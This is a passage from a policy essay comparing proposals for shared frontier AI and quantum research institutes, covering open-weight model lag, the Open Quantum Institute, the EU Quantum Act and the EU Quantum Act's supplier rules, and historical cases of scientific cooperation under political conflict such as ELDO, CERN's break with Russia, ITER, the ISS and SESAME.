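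Brookings calls this a modest aim, but it would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, of which existing European and national funds could supply tens of billions. Unlike Leicht's plan, it would be worth something even if it only partly succeeded. For example, a railway that got a reliable control system would benefit even if the coalition never caught up with OpenAI.

### Free models three months behind

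Brookings also doubts that middle powers should pay for another general-purpose model when Chinese companies give away very good ones. How good they are depends on the measure. One measure, used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

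Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla found 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put an earlier Kimi model about six months behind in July and warned that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag represents more progress than it used to.

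As long as the releases continue, members of a successful joint project would spend $125 billion a year to be perhaps only three to ten months ahead of what they could have downloaded for free.

The blueprint's best reply is that open-weight releases may stop, because security agencies in the United States and China will press companies to keep models private as they become more dangerous. Some licences also restrict military use, and a government may not want a Chinese model in its power grid, in which case the relevant lag is Ergo's six months. Raschka's method also counts only models that the public can use, so it could understate a growing lag if companies or governments kept their best systems to themselves.

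But the models already released would remain available, so if releases ended, middle powers would be a few months behind at first, and the gap would then widen. Preparing for that would cost them much less than racing now. They would need enough chips and skilled people to keep improving the last open model. According to the technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the work on base models begins with choosing or adopting an existing open-weight model, and Tan and colleagues would build their first product on open models too. The largest open models are awkward to run. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, which is too many for most university groups, though a coalition of governments could easily provide them.

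### Airbus or CERN?

The blueprint cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the better comparison for a joint frontier model. The founders would have to win customers in a market that American companies dominate, whereas CERN has never had to compete for customers. The founders would also expect to own something valuable if the project worked. Leicht wants taxpayers to carry the early risk and keep the shares, as they did with Airbus.

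In some respects, building a competitive AI company is harder than the comparison with Airbus suggests. As Tan and colleagues point out, aircraft makers in the 1960s had a small number of customers, many of them close to governments, so governments could arrange orders. Airliners also stay in production for decades and had no free competitors, whereas an AI company has millions of customers, a new product every few months and competitors that are free to use. On the other hand, the first Airbus flew with American engines, so a challenger can depend on an American supplier and still succeed, provided the US government allows the supplier to sell.

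Most of these projects would produce a club good. The blueprint lets the founders decide whether to release their models, but it assumes for illustration that they would license them, and it expects members to share industrial secrets. Under the Brookings proposal, those who contribute would get access. Both proposals aim for economic strength and bargaining power, so they are also strategic technology programmes, though several states would share the advantage. Leicht's project would be the most strategic. Its coalition would need to earn back $500 billion, so it could hardly publish the weights and let everyone else run the model for free.

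Tapestry is the closest to a commons. It plans an open base model, publishes its failures and invites outsiders to contribute, although its partners can keep their own versions private. CERN is a reasonable comparison for that kind of work, but it differs greatly in that its members have already paid for their machine.

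## What would a shared quantum institute do?

Quantum technology has no single machine, like the Large Hadron Collider, that states could fund together. Engineers are still making qubits from superconducting circuits, charged atoms, neutral atoms, particles of light and single electrons in silicon, and nobody knows which will work best. In November 2026 EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer body, chose 16 young companies for a contest to develop commercial quantum computers. *16 European Startups Selected for the Quantum Grand Challenge* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists all five kinds of hardware among their projects. Advisers to the US Department of Energy found broad agreement that it is too early to commit to one kind, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE's Dario Gil Highlights Quantum Computing Roadmap Report*. An international laboratory that spent its money on one big machine would be making that commitment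 sooner than most specialists would.

Scientists also have less need for such a laboratory because they can rent quantum computers from companies. QuEra (2026), a Boston company, has offered a 256-qubit machine through Amazon's cloud service since 2022. It plans to add Libra, its first fault-tolerant computer, in 2028. A fault-tolerant computer corrects its own errors by combining many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit.

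A shared institute could more easily provide fair tests of quantum computers. Naudts, Koruturk and Harmitt point out in *What CERN Brings To Quantum* that almost every claim about a quantum computer's performance comes from the company that sells it. CERN sells no quantum computers and publishes what it finds, so competitors are willing to let it test their equipment. All three writers work for a venture capital firm that invests in quantum companies and would benefit from trusted tests. CERN's quantum results so far are modest. In a 2021 study, it used a 15-qubit IBM machine to sort about 100 particle collisions and did no better than well-tuned ordinary methods. Naudts and colleagues see no sign that CERN plans to build a general-purpose quantum computer. CERN (2025) puts the total budget of its quantum programme at 10.1 million francs, less than 1% of its members' contributions for a single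 year.

The American advisers want something more ambitious, a facility where researchers would work with manufacturers on the hardware, control systems and software. Customers of a commercial cloud service see little of these. The proposed facility would be national, but its researchers would work in a similar way to CERN's visiting teams, who work on their own detectors.

### Computing, communication and sensing

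"Quantum technology" covers three fields with different military value, and states have different reasons to share each one.

Quantum computing is the most sensitive area because it could be used to break codes, and that work is hard to separate from civilian uses. For example, one of the 16 projects in EuroHPC's contest, from the French company Alice & Bob, will explore uses in both quantum simulation and code-breaking.

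Quantum communication mostly protects messages. In the standard method, a sender encodes a secret key in single particles of light, choosing at random between two settings for each one. An eavesdropper has to guess the setting. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess gives the receiver a random bit. If the eavesdropper intercepts every particle, about a quarter of the bits that should match will differ. When the sender and receiver compare 100 of these bits, the chance of finding no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

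A country loses little when a rival's banks get more secure communication links, although it may lose a source of intelligence. The equipment at both ends of a network must also be compatible, so partners gain from common standards. CERN developed a timing system called White Rabbit to synchronise its accelerators to within a fraction of a billionth of a second, and the technology later became part of an international standard. CERN is now testing whether the same fibre can carry both these timing signals and the linked pairs of light particles that a quantum network needs.

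Quantum sensors use atoms or other small systems to measure time, gravity, magnetic fields or motion very precisely. Naudts and colleagues expect sensing to become useful before communication or computing. Sensing is also the largest part of CERN's quantum programme, where physicists are designing equipment to look for axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter.

Armed forces want sensors that let them navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals. A vehicle can work out its position by measuring its own acceleration, but small errors build up. In the simplest case, a constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. If *a* is one millionth of the Earth's gravity, the position is off by about 64 metres after an hour and 6.4 kilometres after ten hours. A sensor 100 times better would reduce the ten-hour error to 64 metres, which would greatly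 help a submarine that cannot surface to check its position.

| | Computing | Communication | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Simulating molecules and materials | Secure links between banks or hospitals | Medical imaging, navigation, physics experiments |
| Military or intelligence use | Reading other states' messages | Protecting one's own messages | Navigating without satellites |
| Timing | First fault-tolerant machines planned for 2028 | European quantum internet planned from 2040 | Probably the first to be useful |
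| Easiest to share | Time on machines | Standards and test networks | Measurements |

### The Open Quantum Institute

The Open Quantum Institute (OQI) in Geneva is the international body with the clearest aim of sharing quantum computing. Companies lend it time on their quantum computers, and it helps researchers use that time on problems related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as health, clean water and food. It does not own or build quantum computers.

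The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for coming technologies, began designing OQI in December 2020. GESDA reasoned in *Open Quantum Institute* that researchers had neglected uses of quantum computing without an obvious business case. Purcell's *CERN joins with leaders from research and industry* lists Microsoft and IBM among the founding supporters in 2022. CERN agreed to host a three-year pilot from March 2024, with the Swiss bank UBS as lead partner. UBS also had a business interest. Its chief risk officer said in GESDA's launch announcement (2023) that a network in the field could help the bank move fast once the technology matured.

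The Open Quantum Institute (OQI) has four aims: to find beneficial uses for quantum computers, widen access to them, train people, and give diplomats a neutral place to discuss how to govern the technology. Much of the training takes place at hackathons, where student teams work on a problem for a few days. Its 2026 events included one in Nairobi with 43 participants and one in Islamabad with more than 45 students. OQI also has a role-playing game for diplomats, set in 2035, when large quantum computers exist but cost too much for most users.

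OQI's partners and members are mainly institutions, including companies and universities, and individuals can join as "friends". States do not govern OQI as they govern CERN. CERN decides which partners to admit, on the advice of a committee it co-chairs with GESDA, and OQI's coordination team decides on members and friends. Partners supply computing time or other substantial help and get publicity and user feedback. Members contribute expertise, contacts or sometimes money and can get free machine time for their projects. The Spanish company Qilimanjaro, for example, joined by offering its cloud service, according to The Quantum Insider's *Qilimanjaro Joins CERN’s Open Quantum Institute to Expand Access* (2025).

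The standard contract, CERN's *Open Quantum Institute Framework Agreement*, is looser than CERN's Convention. Project teams must publish their results openly "insofar as possible". Whoever produces a result owns it and can keep it confidential while deciding whether to patent it. The contract limits CERN's own technology and results to non-military use, but puts no such limit on a company's own results. Either side can leave with three months' notice.

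OQI is therefore fairly close to a scientific commons in who can take part and what they publish, but it relies on donated machine time. A company that needs its machine for paying customers can stop donating, and OQI has no machine of its own to use instead.

### From leaking pipes to a quantum computer

A team first works with experts on the practical problem and on quantum computing to develop its idea into a full proposal. The team has to explain why a quantum method might help, estimate the size of machine it would need and say how it would compare the result with the best ordinary method. Outside experts then decide whether the team can test the idea on a simulator, an ordinary computer that imitates a small quantum one. The last step is to run it on a real quantum computer.

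Huber, in *The Open Quantum Institute, a multilateral governance initiative for quantum computing*, gives the example of water pipes, which can lose up to 60% of the fresh water they carry. Sensors can locate leaks but are expensive, so a city has to choose a few sites for them. The team turned this into a standard mathematical problem in which each possible site is a dot, and two dots are joined if sensors there would largely duplicate each other. The task is to choose as many dots as possible with no two joined. With five sites in a row, each joined to its neighbours, the answer is the first, third and fifth. A city has far too many combinations to check one by one. Neutral atoms suit the problem because two atoms that are close together cannot both enter the same excited state, so atoms can represent the sites, and this physical limit prevents two joined sites from both being chosen.

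According to GESDA's *Progress Report 2024* (2025), this was one of the two most advanced projects, both at the simulator stage by the end of 2024. The Open Quantum Institute's *From ideation to proof of concept* (2025) reports that the institute had supported 19 projects by September 2025. In May 2025, panels with 42 experts assessed eight full proposals. They advanced one, gave four of them more time and ended three. The one that advanced aims to predict the properties of molecules that could become new antibiotics. The institute's *2025 OQI Use Case White Paper* (2025) added seven projects by experts from ten countries.

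The panels' strictness counts in OQI's favour, since it would have been easy to advance all eight projects and announce a success. But a project can succeed without beating an ordinary computer now, as long as its method aims to do so on a future fault-tolerant quantum machine. So far OQI has trained people and sorted promising ideas from weak ones, which is useful and cheap, but it has not shown that quantum computing helps with any of these problems.

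OQI has achieved more in diplomacy than in science. Huber lists 21 countries whose missions in Geneva took part, including India and Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and the United States, but not China or Russia. India also sits on the advisory committee, according to Rediff's *GESDA and CERN Partner to Ensure Quantum Computing Accessibility for All* (2026). These governments give up little by taking part, because nobody asks them to supply machines or share secrets.

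OQI has not published a plan for after the pilot. The timeline in Open Quantum Institute's *Our journey* ends with 2024–2026 and lists no later host or funder. The support UBS announced was for the three-year pilot. OQI still had a food security event in Brazil scheduled to run until 2 December 2026. If CERN stopped hosting OQI, teams could finish projects they had already signed under the standard contract, but they would need a new agreement to start others.

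### The EU Quantum Act

On 25 November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, presented a proposed Quantum Act that combines shared research facilities with rules to favour European suppliers. The Commission had already described quantum as a "critical and dual-use technology" in *Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act* (2025).

The research part would link leading institutes in a network, so that a physicist in one country could use a laboratory in another. A shared service platform would give scientists and companies a single way to access quantum computers, simulators and medical imaging equipment. It would extend the pilot access that EuroHPC opened to four of its six quantum computers in June 2026.

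The Commission also proposes "Grand Challenges", funding competitions for specific technical problems. The Greek technology site Infocom lists fault-tolerant computers, navigation without satellites and open-source software among the subjects. Anyone could use the software, as in a commons, but a government might treat navigation as part of a strategic programme and not let the winner of that contest sell abroad. EuroHPC's current challenge, which began although the Act is not yet law, is mainly industrial policy. It gives each of 16 companies up to €300,000 over four months, or up to €4.8 million in total, to bring its technology closer to market.

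The rules on public contracts are the most openly strategic part of the proposal. Public bodies could buy certain quantum technologies only from companies under European control or from approved international partners. El Español's *Quantum Act* (2026) explains that control means decisive influence over the company, wherever its offices or factories are. An American company that builds quantum computers in Germany could therefore lose a contract to a French company that uses American parts. Libnanews notes that the proposal does not require every part to come from Europe. The Commission could make exceptions under agreements that give European suppliers similar access abroad.

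| Part of the Quantum Act | Who would benefit directly | Commons or strategic? |
|---|---|---|
| Research network | Researchers at institutes across Europe | Mostly commons |
| Shared service platform | Scientists and companies, under each facility's rules | Commons if outsiders can apply on merit |
| Grand Challenges | Winning teams, and everyone if the software is open | Mixed |
| Limits on suppliers | Companies under EU control and approved partners | Strategic |
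| Investment fund for "sovereign" technologies | Companies in quantum, AI, chips and other fields | Strategic |

The supplier limits could hinder the institute's research. If they cover machines for scientists, European researchers might have to use a second-best computer while their competitors rent the best one. The risk is greater while five kinds of hardware are still competing, because the winning kind might have no good European maker. EuroHPC's 16 companies cover all five, which makes that outcome less likely. A guaranteed public customer could also help one of these companies survive long enough to catch up, which is why governments promised early orders to Airbus.

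Another part of the Act would protect European data without taking anything away from foreign scientists. Public bodies in critical sectors would have to include replacement encryption in certain digital purchases, starting with procedures opened six months after the law takes effect. If no suitable product existed, they would need a plan for switching later.

The Commission wants Europe to have quantum computers with 100 logical qubits around 2030 and with thousands of logical qubits by 2035. The Act has no fixed new budget and would draw on existing programmes, national funds and the EU's long-term budget from 2028. EuroHPC or its successor would run most of the research and infrastructure. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which could still change the rules on foreign suppliers.

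### An atomic agency for quantum and AI

The legal scholar Mauritz Kop has proposed a body whose role would go beyond research, an international "atomic agency" for quantum technology and AI modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Institutions have done little to follow up on the idea. At an Open Quantum Institute launch workshop, diplomats met experts from UNESCO, the OECD, the UN's telecommunications agency and its disarmament research institute to discuss how states might jointly govern quantum computing in future, but they were far from drafting rules for inspectors.

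Quantum computers would be hard to inspect because inspectors would not know what to count. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, and AI inspectors could at least start with large data centres. A superconducting quantum computer needs powerful refrigerators, but a register of refrigerators would not cover neutral-atom computers, which rely on lasers and vacuum chambers that many physics laboratories own for other reasons. Inspectors could not rely on finding a very large building either, because QuEra plans to fit more than 20,000 physical qubits into a single processing core.

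Unlike nuclear weapons, quantum code-breaking also has a technical defence. Once everyone has replaced their current encryption, a rival with a quantum computer can read little except messages recorded before the change. States might therefore do better to spend the next ten years changing their encryption than negotiating inspections. New encryption doesn't defend against military sensors, but an agency would find those even harder to count.

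The better argument for Kop's agency is that it would combine the two fields. Suppose a shared AI institute would give state A a net gain of 6 and state B 2, while a quantum institute would give A 2 and B 6. If both states care enough about gaps in gains, with a *k* above 0.5 in Grieco's formula, B refuses the AI institute and A refuses the quantum one. A single institute for both fields would give each state 8, so they could join at any *k*. In practice, few countries could offset the American lead in AI with quantum research, but a combined institute might work among middle powers.

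A joint institute would also have practical advantages. The American advisers expect quantum processors eventually to work alongside the Department of Energy's AI systems and supercomputers, and EuroHPC already handles both the AI gigafactories and Europe's public quantum computers. But EuroHPC buys machines and funds projects, and doing that for both fields is much easier than combining their laboratory work. In a joint laboratory, security rules for frontier AI could spread to quantum physicists whose work involves no dangerous secrets.

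### Can states share a finished machine?

Using a quantum computer is different from owning one or knowing how to build one. The common view that states can share early quantum science but not finished machines is only half right, because it ignores this difference. It does fit American policy on fundamental research and the export controls on the best quantum computers.

A finished quantum computer is in some ways easier to share than a finished AI model. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it anywhere, but a customer who rents an hour on a quantum computer gets only the answer. The operator can limit how long a job runs and normally sees its instructions, so it could refuse a job that looks like code-breaking. Researchers have designed methods that could defeat this screening by hiding a calculation from the computer's owner, but an operator need not offer them.

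The first fault-tolerant machines will probably be too small to break common encryption. A textbook version of Shor's method needs about 2*n* logical qubits and roughly *n*³ operations to factor a number with *n* binary digits. A common encryption key has 2,048 binary digits, so factoring it would take about 4,100 logical qubits and 8.6 billion operations. QuEra's Libra should manage about a million operations, too few by a factor of several thousand. The company's next machine, due in 2028 or 2029, should have more than 1,000 logical qubits and manage a billion operations. That is still short of the textbook requirement, but newer methods need fewer qubits, so the real gap is smaller. The thousands of logical qubits that the EU wants by 2035 could be enough.

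Some early research is already difficult to share. A mathematical method for breaking codes with half as many qubits would make code-breaking possible sooner without any improvement in hardware, though publishing it would also warn the people defending against such attacks. Companies keep the details of their hardware secret long before it is good enough to threaten anyone. The American advisers found that researchers need to see more of how the machines work, and that this would require new agreements to protect the makers' intellectual property.

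The common view is much more accurate for sensors. A chemist in Nairobi can use a quantum computer in Boston remotely, but a ship needs its navigation sensor on board. To share the benefit, a state has to hand over the device, and the recipient can take it apart.

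## When has shared science survived political conflict?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere. Negotiations over this offer, known as the Baruch Plan, had failed by the end of the year.

The idea came from a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department that March. They did not believe inspectors alone could stop a state from making bombs in secret. Their Atomic Development Authority would own the world's raw materials for bombs, run every dangerous plant and do research, including on weapons, in its own large centres. This is close to the single monitored project that some people now want for AI. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so no side would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

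Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American offer at the United Nations, made it harder to accept. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no Security Council member could veto, and he wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this order gave the United States a hidden veto, because it could find out what the Soviet Union had and then pull out before giving up anything important. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted disarmament to come first. Under his proposal, states would destroy all their bombs, which at that point meant American bombs, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the Security Council veto would stay.

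In December, ten of the twelve states on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither superpower was still negotiating seriously, and both mainly wanted the propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", pointing to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and to rival interests around the world. The failure is therefore a poor test of whether military value alone prevents cooperation. Cooperation also never started in this case, whereas members who quit an existing institute would lose its staff, buildings and unfinished work.

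### ESRO and ELDO

In 1964, European governments unintentionally began something closer to an experiment when they officially set up two space organisations. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) would launch scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) would build a rocket. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands belonged to both.

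Russo writes in *The Definition of ESRO's First Scientific Satellite Programme (1961-1966)* that the scientists who proposed ESRO had CERN in mind. ESRO had a council with two delegates from each state, and research groups built their instruments at home, much as university groups build CERN's detectors. According to SpaceNews, ESRO launched seven scientific satellites on American rockets, about half as many as it had planned.

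ELDO never put a satellite into orbit. Its rocket, Europa, had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage, with an Italian test satellite on top. Eleven rockets flew between 1964 and 1971. The British stage, a converted missile called Blue Streak, worked from the start. On its first flight the engine stopped six seconds early because fuel was sloshing in the tanks, but ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014) still counts the launch as a success. The upper stages were less reliable. The French stage failed to ignite on one flight in 1967 and failed to separate on another that year. The German stage failed in 1968 and again in 1969. In 1970 all three stages worked, but the nose cone stayed on and its weight kept the satellite out of orbit. In 1971 the guidance system failed and the rocket exploded. ELDO had planned 15 launches, according to the Deutsches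 Museum's *Europa-Launcher rocket*, but ended the programme after the 1971 launch.

In 1961, Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who helped found both CERN and ESRO, had warned that it would be hard to match three stages and a satellite from four different countries. For the last launch, the stages travelled to French Guiana separately. According to an eyewitness account in Krige and Russo's *Reflections on Europe in Space* (1994), each came with a national team that had written its own software to monitor its own part. ELDO's secretariat could do little about this, because each government controlled its stage and placed the contracts with its own companies. The budget grew to almost four times the original estimate.

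Krige and Russo show that the usual explanation, that politicians ignored the experts, is too simple, since a group of German engineers, scientists and industrialists unanimously advised their government to join. They put more weight on why governments kept control of their own rocket stages. Some of the reasons were strategic. A rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead, and President de Gaulle wanted British know-how, some of it American in origin, for French nuclear missiles. Separate contracts let each state decide how much to tell its partners. There was also a practical reason. Blue Streak, the British stage, was almost ready while Germany was starting nearly from scratch, so it made little sense to take Blue Streak away from the people who were finishing it.

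ELDO's strategic purpose therefore contributed to its poor engineering, but it did not make failure inevitable. Europe's next rocket, Ariane, had the same purpose and many of the same backers, but France paid the largest share and managed the whole rocket. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight in December 1979.

ESRO's success also needs qualifying, because it survived largely by becoming less like CERN. Its members quarrelled about contracts. French companies received a share of them about twice as large as France's share of the budget, while Danish and Spanish companies received less than half of their countries' shares. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970, and Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites that its industry had hardly helped to build. The governments settled these disputes by letting each state choose which programmes to pay for. Only science remained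 compulsory, because they feared that too few states would volunteer to fund it. In 1975 ESRO and what remained of ELDO became the European Space Agency (ESA), and science eventually shrank to about 10% of the budget.

### CERN and Russia

CERN kept up its links with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War. The Soviet Union and its allies had founded their own laboratory in 1956, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, and the two laboratories soon exchanged visitors. In 1967 CERN signed a formal agreement with the Soviet Union, which had just built the world's most powerful accelerator at Serpukhov. CERN supplied equipment to extract the beam, and in return its physicists could run experiments there. Each side got something it could not get at home, and the work continued after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

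Russia later helped build the Large Hadron Collider's detectors. For one of them, Russian workers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy's wartime stores and made them into parts, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status. Ukraine was an associate member, so the war was between two of CERN's partners. CERN also stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*). In spring 2023 the experimental teams decided to leave Russian institutes out of their author lists.

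Russia had never been a member of CERN, so the final break did not require an expulsion. CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the agreement with Belarus expire on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024, according to CERN (2023).

About 500 of the roughly 17,000 scientists who work on CERN's research worldwide lost their place. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that around 90 others had moved to institutes elsewhere and could stay, because the Council's decision applied to institutes and not to Russian nationals. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, about 0.2% of what CERN's members contribute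 annually, and equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. Some experiments lost people who knew how particular equipment worked, though CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought they had passed on their knowledge in most cases.

The institute at Dubna kept its own agreement with CERN. It is legally an international organisation, and its 16 member countries are mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. When the CERN Council considered renewing the agreement in June 2022, a simple majority of the member states voting was enough to decide, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The Council later chose not to end it, but the link is now much weaker. The two laboratories withdrew each other's observer status and cancelled their joint conferences, according to Meduza (2024). Existing work can continue, but they cannot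 start new projects or bring in new people.

Critics of this exception say Dubna is international mainly in name. Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's large detectors, told Physics Today that Dubna works with at least 78 Russian institutes under foreign sanctions for seeking goods for the military. President Putin visited in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security.

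Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped start the Science4Peace Forum, wants to keep CERN's link with Dubna as a channel of communication. Opponents of the wider break with Russia argue that it goes against CERN's history of working across borders. Sasha Glazov, a physicist who grew up in Dubna, fears that young Russians who cannot work at CERN will look to Asia instead or put their skills to military use. Gerson Sher spent decades promoting scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and then Russia, but he supports the break and says the Cold War precedent doesn't apply because this is "a hot war".

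Sher's distinction is a good reason not to assume that what worked in 1968 would work now. The case for the break is strongest for institutes that publicly backed the war or worked on weapons. Its main weakness is that nobody has shown that the break made the war harder to fight. Glazov's warning is also unproven. CERN could act on principle partly because it gave up little by doing so.

### Russia's place in ITER

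ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has kept Russia as a full member. The project grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Fusion power was then an attractive subject for superpower cooperation because it was decades away. The members are now China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Senior representatives of all seven attended the council meeting in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

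The EU covers 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the other members 9.1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The members contribute about nine-tenths of the cost in kind, by making parts of the reactor at home. Russia's share includes gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with electromagnetic waves, and a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across that helps hold the fuel in place. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, eight months after the invasion.

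In-kind contributions give each country's industry experience and give members more to lose from a quarrel, but they also risk the kind of trouble ELDO had. In 2022 ITER's engineers found that sections of the reactor vessel did not match closely enough to weld together, and the repairs added to years of delay. But ITER, unlike ELDO, had a complete common design before its members divided up the work.

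ITER members also share what they learn. Whoever invents something while working for ITER owns it, but must license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial power plants, the other members can get a licence on terms at least as good as those the owner gives outsiders. Even a member that makes only one kind of part therefore has access to inventions from the whole machine. This access is a club good, and Russia has it as a member.

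The ITER Agreement has no provision for expelling a member. Since 2017 any member except the EU, which is the host, has been able to leave, but a member that leaves must still pay its full share of construction. If it leaves after the reactor starts running, it must also help pay for dismantling it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the council must agree unanimously to admit members or change how they share the cost, so Russia can veto these decisions. When Britain considered a new formal link to ITER in 2023, it would have needed Russia's consent, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

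Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, argues that Europe uses these rules as an excuse. According to the summary in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), Lapenko objects that Russia gets access to advanced technology, some with possible military uses, and that ITER's legal immunities weaken sanctions. Lapenko also cites CERN's break with Russia as proof that the real obstacle is a lack of political will.

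Removing Russia from ITER would be harder than it was at CERN, which weakens the comparison. CERN only had to let a contract run out, but ITER's other members would have to break their agreement, rewrite it with Russia's consent or start again without Russia. Lapenko has a stronger argument about sanctions, since the EU chose to exempt ITER from them and could narrow the exemption. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, has replied that direct ties with Russia in this field are minimal and that running the reactor will not depend on Russian intellectual property, according to Antena 3's *UE spune că e imposibil să excludă Rusia din proiectul ITER*.

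With each part Russia delivers to France, such as a magnet, the other members need Russia less, and Russia has more to lose by leaving because it has paid for more of the machine. Russia does not seem eager to leave. Its science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the site in July 2026 and called the project "a unique space of trust", according to ITER's *Member visit* (2026).

### The International Space Station

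Russia also stayed in the International Space Station program, although the 1998 agreement between the partner governments allows any of them to leave on one year's notice. The station's engineering was a much greater obstacle to leaving than the agreement.

Neither the Russian nor the American half of the International Space Station was designed to fly alone. The station sinks by roughly two kilometres a month because of the thin air at its altitude, and for most of its life it has relied on Russian engines and cargo ships to push it back up. The American side supplies electricity to the Russian side and uses heavy spinning wheels to keep the station pointing the right way. Russian thrusters have to help when the wheels reach their limit, as they sometimes do.

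The crews depend on each other as well. In December 2022, ten months into the war, a Russian capsule docked at the station lost its coolant. It was supposed to take two Russians and an American, Frank Rubio, back to Earth. NASA moved Rubio's seat lining into an American capsule so that he could escape in an emergency before Russia's replacement capsule arrived. All three eventually came home in the replacement.

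Relations between the United States and Russia were much worse outside the International Space Station than on it. NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, but exempted the station. In 2022 the head of Russia's space agency suggested that sanctions could cause the station to fall on the United States or Europe, and his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. In 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

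The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station in 1993 partly because American officials hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. The station was therefore always closer to military concerns than particle physics was, yet Russia's participation in it has outlasted its cooperation with CERN.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, ESA kept working with it on the space station but ended their partnership on ExoMars, a Mars rover mission. ESA had already built the rover, which was due to launch in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. ESA could not fly the mission as planned without Russia, but it suspended the partnership three weeks after the invasion and ended it that summer. It put the rover into storage and found other partners for a launch no earlier than 2028. The rover could be stored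 for six years, but the station had people aboard and could not be left unattended for long without putting it at risk.

Partners can also become less dependent on each other. American cargo ships can now raise the International Space Station's orbit too, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a craft that will bring the station down at the end of its life. Russia's threat to leave would matter less today than it did in 2022.

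### Israel and Iran at SESAME

Israel and Iran are both members of SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that opened in 2017. Its ring of fast-moving electrons produces intense X-rays, which researchers use to study materials, proteins and archaeological finds. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, suggested creating it under UNESCO, as CERN had been, and its structure follows CERN's, according to CERN Courier (2003).

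SESAME's members have had more reason to leave than CERN's. Iran does not recognise Israel, and Turkey and Cyprus have no diplomatic relations. Assassins killed two Iranian scientists who had worked on the project, and an Israeli minister stayed away from the opening because of a dispute with Jordan, Middle East Eye reported. Chris Llewellyn Smith, who then chaired the council, told Viney that SESAME was the only body outside the UN with Israel and Iran "in the same room".

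Iran and Israel fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. In May 2026, the council of SESAME, the shared research laboratory in Jordan, held its 48th meeting at ESRF, the European X-ray laboratory in Grenoble. ESRF (2026) still listed both countries as SESAME members, along with Cyprus, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Bahrain, a founder, was no longer on the list.

Membership is weaker evidence of cooperation than joint research, because a state can remain a member while its scientists stay away. Sanctions have also made it difficult for Iran to pay its share. But continued membership still has some value, because scientists from both countries could return to the laboratory without a new treaty. Membership also costs little and exposes few secrets, which may be why neither government has left.

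### Four possible conditions

These cases suggest four things that might help shared science survive political conflict, though none works every time: distance from practical application, partners that depend on each other, rules that make it hard to leave, and a scientific community with political patrons.

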